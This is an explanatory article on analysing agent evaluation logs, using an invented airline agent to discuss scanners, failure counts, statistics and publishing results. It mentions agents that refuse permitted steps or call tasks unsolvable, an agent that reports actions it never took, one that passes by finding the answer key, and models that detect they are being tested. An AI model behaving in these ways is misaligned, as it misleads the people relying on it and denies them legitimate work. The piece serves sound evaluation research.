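| Validate the scanner | Check the labels against human labels | Compares both on logs not used to write the rubric |
| Use the results | Relate the labels to passes and failures | Reports counts with their uncertainty |

The question determines how much evidence the airline needs. If the airline asks whether the agent ever deletes a booking without permission, one confirmed case is enough. The search should then miss as few cases as possible, even if it raises many false alarms. If the airline asks what share of failures come from misread policies, false alarms distort the answer as much as missed cases do.

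Logs are often less complete than they look. An agent's instructions can come from the test, the harness and the model's provider, and a reviewer who sees only some of them may mistake obedience for an error. Reviewers also need to see tool replies. In AgentHarm, a test of harmful behaviour by agents, error messages contained a file path with the word "benchmark", which revealed to the model that it was in a test. According to Dubois and colleagues, researchers discovered this only later.

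Reviewers can find problems by picking logs that look odd, such as a success after very few steps or a run that hit its token limit. Dubois and colleagues recommend this for exploration but warn that it is not rigorous evidence on its own. Reviewers need random samples of both failures and passes to estimate how many problems there are. If they read every failure but only a quarter of the passes, each problem they find in a pass represents about four problems among all the passes.

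Dubois and colleagues illustrate the later steps with a cybersecurity test on which performance was unexpectedly low. Some logs showed agents declining steps as "too dangerous" or stopping halfway. A search for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry" found a few refusals but missed others that were worded differently. The researchers then wrote a rubric with four categories, ranging from an honest attempt to persistent refusal, and had a language model apply it. At first, the grading model sometimes carried on with the hacking task instead of grading the log, so they made its instructions clearer. They also advise asking a scanner to quote the relevant passage, because scanners sometimes report things that are not in the log.

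In a check on 400 logs, the scanner's labels matched a researcher's labels 99% of the time. The researchers then noticed that some agents had abandoned the task by calling it unsolvable. They widened one category to include this and compared the scanner with the same labelled logs again, so the second comparison was not a held-out test of the rubric. Kirgis and colleagues advise testers to do the final check on logs that were not used to refine the rubric. The airline could write its rubric from failures on development items and check it on logs from the sealed test.

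Finally, the airline should compare how often a problem appears in passes and in failures. Suppose a tool error occurred in 40 of 200 runs. The agent passed 20 of those 40 and 144 of the other 160. The ratio of the two success rates is

(20 / 40) / (144 / 160) = 0.56,

so runs with a tool error succeeded little more than half as often. The errors may not have caused the failures, because complicated requests could lead to both. The airline could find out by repairing the tool and running the agent with and without the repair on its development items.

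### Is log analysis worth the cost?

Critics of log analysis can object that testers who distrust a score have little reason to trust a language model that applies a complicated rubric to the logs, and that somebody would have to check the model's judgments too. The work is also expensive. A strong model may have to read logs of a million tokens several times while testers refine the rubric, and the same money could pay for more test items.

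Kirgis and colleagues reply that looking for one behaviour in a text is much easier than acting coherently over thousands of steps, so a model that is unreliable as an agent can still be a competent grader. They add that the grader needs to read each log only a few times, and that reading a small set of logs closely is more useful than doing more runs.

Their reply on cost is convincing for a test like the airline's. Doubling the test from 200 items to 400 would narrow the margin of error from about 5 points to about 4 but wouldn't explain any of the failures. One person could read all the failures in a few days.

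Their reply on reliability is less convincing, given their own results. GPT-5's search for faulty tasks in τ-bench Airline had a recall of 92% (the share of confirmed faults it found) but a precision of only 66% (the share of its flags that were right). Testers who know both figures can correct a count:

true number ≈ number of flags × precision / recall.

GPT-5 flagged 35 tasks, and 35 × 0.66 / 0.92 is about 25, the number the researchers had confirmed.

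The correction can fail on a different set of logs, because precision depends on how common the problem is. GPT-5 wrongly flagged 12 of the 25 sound tasks. At the same error rates, on a test with only 5 faulty tasks out of 50, it would find four or five of them and wrongly flag about 22 sound ones, so fewer than one in five of its flags would be correct. A report that relies on automated labels should therefore state the scanner's precision and recall, how many logs people checked, and where those logs came from.

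Kirgis and colleagues defend reading the records of an agent's successful runs, even though a success by an unexpected route is still a success. They argue that a test is meant to predict how an agent will behave later, so it matters whether a success would survive a small change in the set-up. For example, an agent that passes a test by finding the answer key can't use that method on a customer's message, which doesn't contain one.

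### A model report for 200 requests

Suppose the airline runs one version of its agent once on each of 200 held-out requests. The figures below are invented, but a report could present such results like this:

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| System | Version 14, with its model, prompt, settings and harness; engineers chose it from 20 versions using other items |
| Test | 200 requests from new customers, one attempt each, first use of this set |
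| Pass rate | 164 of 200, or 82% (95% interval 76% to 87%) |
| Review of failures | Two people read all 36 and agreed on the cause of 31 before discussion |
| Suspected false failures | 4 of 36 |
| Suspected false passes | 3 of 60 randomly chosen passes, or 5% (95% interval 2% to 14%) |
| Corrected success rate | About 80% (roughly 73% to 87%) |

Adding the 4 suspected false failures to the 164 passes and subtracting 5% of those passes, or about 8, gives a corrected rate of about 160 of 200. The report should give both rates, since readers will want to compare the uncorrected 82% with other published scores.

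The next table sorts the failures by cause and severity. A minor failure wastes someone's time, a moderate one makes a customer lose money or a booking that staff can restore, and a severe one does harm that staff cannot undo.

| Cause | Minor | Moderate | Severe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misread the airline's policy | 9 | 3 | 0 | 12 |
| Stopped before finishing | 8 | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| Used a booking tool wrongly | 2 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
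| Reported an action it had not taken | 0 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Suspected false failure | – | – | – | 4 |
| All failures | 19 | 11 | 2 | 36 |

These counts are uncertain too. The agent misread the policy in 12 of 200 requests, or 6%, with a 95% interval from about 3% to 10%. It may therefore misread policies no more often than it stops early. The two severe failures are 1% of requests, with an interval from about 0.1% to 3.6%.

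The report then describes at least two cases and says how the reviewers chose them:

- Typical case, drawn at random from the 12 misread policies: a customer asked to move a flight by one day. The policy allowed a free change, but the agent refused, and the customer had to telephone the service desk.
- Worst case, the most harmful of the 200 attempts: a customer asked to cancel the return half of a journey. The agent cancelled both halves and said that the outward flight was unaffected. A real customer would have learned the truth at the airport.

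Without these labels, readers might assume that the agent regularly cancels people's journeys, or that refusing a free change is the worst thing it does. Choosing the typical example at random also keeps the airline from picking a flattering one.

### What no severe failures in 300 runs can prove

As with leaked bookings, 300 runs without a severe failure still allow a true rate of about 1% at the 95% confidence level. To see why, suppose each run has a probability p of severe failure, independently of the others. The chance of n runs without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, testers set this chance to 5%:

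(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3 / n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the airline handles 10,000 requests a day, an upper limit of 1% allows up to 100 severe failures a day. Lowering the limit to one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 runs with no severe failures.

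The limit is higher if the runs are not independent. Suppose the airline ran 60 requests five times each. If the agent does nearly the same thing every time, the 300 runs provide little more evidence than 60, and the limit is closer to 5%. Missed failures also raise the limit: if reviewers notice only 80% of severe failures, it is 3 / (0.8 × 300), or 1.25%, after 300 apparently clean runs. The airline should write "none in 300 runs, upper limit about 1%" and state how many different requests it used.

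### Publishing failures without using up the test

The airline can publish all the counts above with little risk to the test. Publishing the requests and expected answers is riskier, because later models may train on them. Even if the request about the cancelled journey stays inside the company, it becomes development data once the engineers change the agent to prevent that failure.

Testers have four main ways to deal with this conflict:

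| Remedy | What readers get | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Publish items after retiring them | Complete records | Nobody outside can check the score while it is current |
| Describe failures without reproducing them | Causes, counts and paraphrased cases | Readers have to trust the labels |
| Give outside evaluators gated access | A check by people who have read the logs | The test's owner may choose who gets in |
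| Replace each item released | Some complete records at once | New items cost money and may differ in difficulty |

The data company Scale AI developed DualChem, a test of 600 chemistry questions, with a centre at NIST, and a Scale executive said that the data was held out. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, the best models answered about 67% of the questions correctly. Models also usually answered even when they had recognized that a question might serve harmful purposes. From this description, readers learn about a worrying pattern without getting questions that someone could train on or misuse, but they can't check whether Scale judged the answers correctly.

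Evaluators need the logs themselves to check whether a particular failure was fair. Kirgis and colleagues propose gated access, which allows this check, together with anonymized logs, in response to worries about contamination, trade secrets and privacy. NIST's testing program on unseen data offers developers performance results across several fields and comparisons with other models, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*. These results help rank models, but evaluators can't use them to judge individual failures.

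Replacing released items can raise a system's score even when the system hasn't improved. Suppose the airline publishes its agent's 36 failed requests and writes 36 new ones of ordinary difficulty. If the agent is consistent, it will pass the 164 old requests again and about 82% of the new ones, raising its score to about 97%. The airline should instead release a random sample of all its items. Of 40 randomly chosen requests, about 7 would be failures and 33 passes, so replacing them with similar requests would leave the test about as difficult as before.

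It makes sense for the airline to publish the counts and paraphrased cases immediately, let an outside reviewer read all the logs, and release the complete set after retiring it. Every version would have to leave out customers' personal details.

### Moving a repaired failure to a regression set

A failure that engineers have repaired is still useful for checking that the fault has not returned. Software developers keep such cases in a regression set, which they run again after every change. Meng (2026), in *Failure-Centered Runtime Evaluation for Deployed Trilingual Public-Space Agents*, applies the idea to a digital receptionist that answers visitors in Mandarin, Cantonese and English in the lobby of a financial institution. The procedure, called PSA-Eval, has four steps:

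1. Mark the failure, recording the question, language, topic, system version and reviewers' notes.
2. Patch the smallest part of the system that will correct it, and link the change to the failure.
3. Regress, by running the original question again with similar questions and the versions in the other two languages.
4. Close the case after three regression runs in a row without the failure or any new failure from the same source.

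Meng describes three runs as a minimum engineering compromise, but this is a weak standard for intermittent failures. A failure that still occurs in one run out of five has a 51% chance of not appearing in three runs. If engineers keep rerunning the set until they get three clean runs in a row, they will eventually close almost any intermittent case. Showing with 95% confidence that a failure occurs in less than 10% of runs takes 29 clean runs.

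The evidence so far concerns finding failures; Meng, who works for a technology company, has not yet tested whether the full cycle reduces them. In a pilot with 81 answers, the receptionist averaged 23.15 points out of 24. But when Meng compared answers to the same question in the three languages, scores differed by at least 3 points for 5 of the 27 questions, and by 9 points for one. An automatic judge had rated the two lowest-scoring answers "excellent".

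A report needs to list regression results separately from results on new requests. Suppose the airline's engineers repair 24 of the 36 failures and run the same 200 requests again. If nothing else changes, the agent will pass 188, or 94%. On 200 new requests it might pass only 84%, because some repairs fix only a single request. The 94% is evidence that the repairs still work, but the 84% is an estimate of how the agent will handle its next customers.

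### The case for standard item-level releases

Secrecy is a much weaker reason to withhold results on public benchmarks, because anyone can already read the items. In *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that every evaluation should by default release its items, test conditions, responses and scores in one format. Their archive, OpenEval, holds more than 10.7 million responses by 444 models to over 160,000 items.

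Item-level results can expose faults in a test that a list of failures would not. One method calculates, for each item, the correlation between models' results on that item and their total scores on the rest of the test. A correlation near zero or below means that strong models do no better on the item than weak ones, which may indicate an error in the answer key. The calculation needs both passes and failures from many models.

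Jiang and colleagues also looked for groups of items on which models tended to succeed or fail together. In a bAbI test of basic deduction, models read facts such as "Wolves are afraid of mice" and "Emily is a wolf", then say what Emily is afraid of. The items fell into three groups that largely followed the correct answer. In one group, the answer to all 240 items was "sheep", and in another, the answer to 326 of 329 items was "wolf". The models may therefore have differed partly in their tendency to name certain animals.

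The most serious objection to releasing items and responses is that it makes contamination worse. Jiang and colleagues reply that developers can use the releases to filter test items out of their training data, and that outsiders can use them to investigate suspected leaks. But filtering works only if developers choose to do it, and a careless or dishonest developer could train on the released items. Jiang and colleagues also suggest combining releases with held-out items, verified access or a fixed delay, which is a better answer for tests still in use.

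They accept that releases take work, but point out that the models have already produced the responses, so nobody has to pay to run the models again. Someone still has to convert, check and upload the data. A shared format reduces this work for each contributor, but the archive needs lasting support.

### How far developers comply

Government guidance on reporting is voluntary and still unfinished. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments until 31 March 2026 on a draft, NIST AI 800-2. The draft covers setting objectives, running a test, and analysing and reporting the results, according to ExecutiveGov. Researchers at Princeton University urged NIST to make reliability an objective alongside accuracy. NIST does not appear to have published a final version by 24 November 2026, when it invited comments on another draft in *Towards Best Practices for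 Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

The best figures on current practice come from *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), which presents a system for tracing published scores to the evidence behind them. For GPT-5's reported score of 0.994 on MATH, the system identifies the organization that ran the test, the 500-problem version it used, the subset of advanced problems and the accuracy measure. It also shows which details are missing. The system covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and more than 100,000 results.

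Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5% of results lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the randomness setting or the limit on output length. Every result from a test of agents lacked the evaluation plan and limits. The collection had results from both the developer and an outside party for 180 combinations of model and benchmark. For these combinations, outside parties supplied 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and developers supplied 0.0%.

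These figures may understate what developers disclose, because the system relies on leaderboards, converted test files and user contributions, and could miss a setting that appears only in a developer's technical report. But readers who compare published scores face much the same difficulty. In 94 of the 181 cases where several organizations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold. The threshold does not account for random variation, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

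A developer could report all of these settings without disclosing any failures. Publishing logs would disclose much more, and the leaderboards for SWE-bench, SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench have begun to do this. Kirgis and colleagues want developers to publish logs from their pre-release tests too, with gated access where necessary. They write that developers currently ask the public to trust the benchmark results in model releases without evidence.
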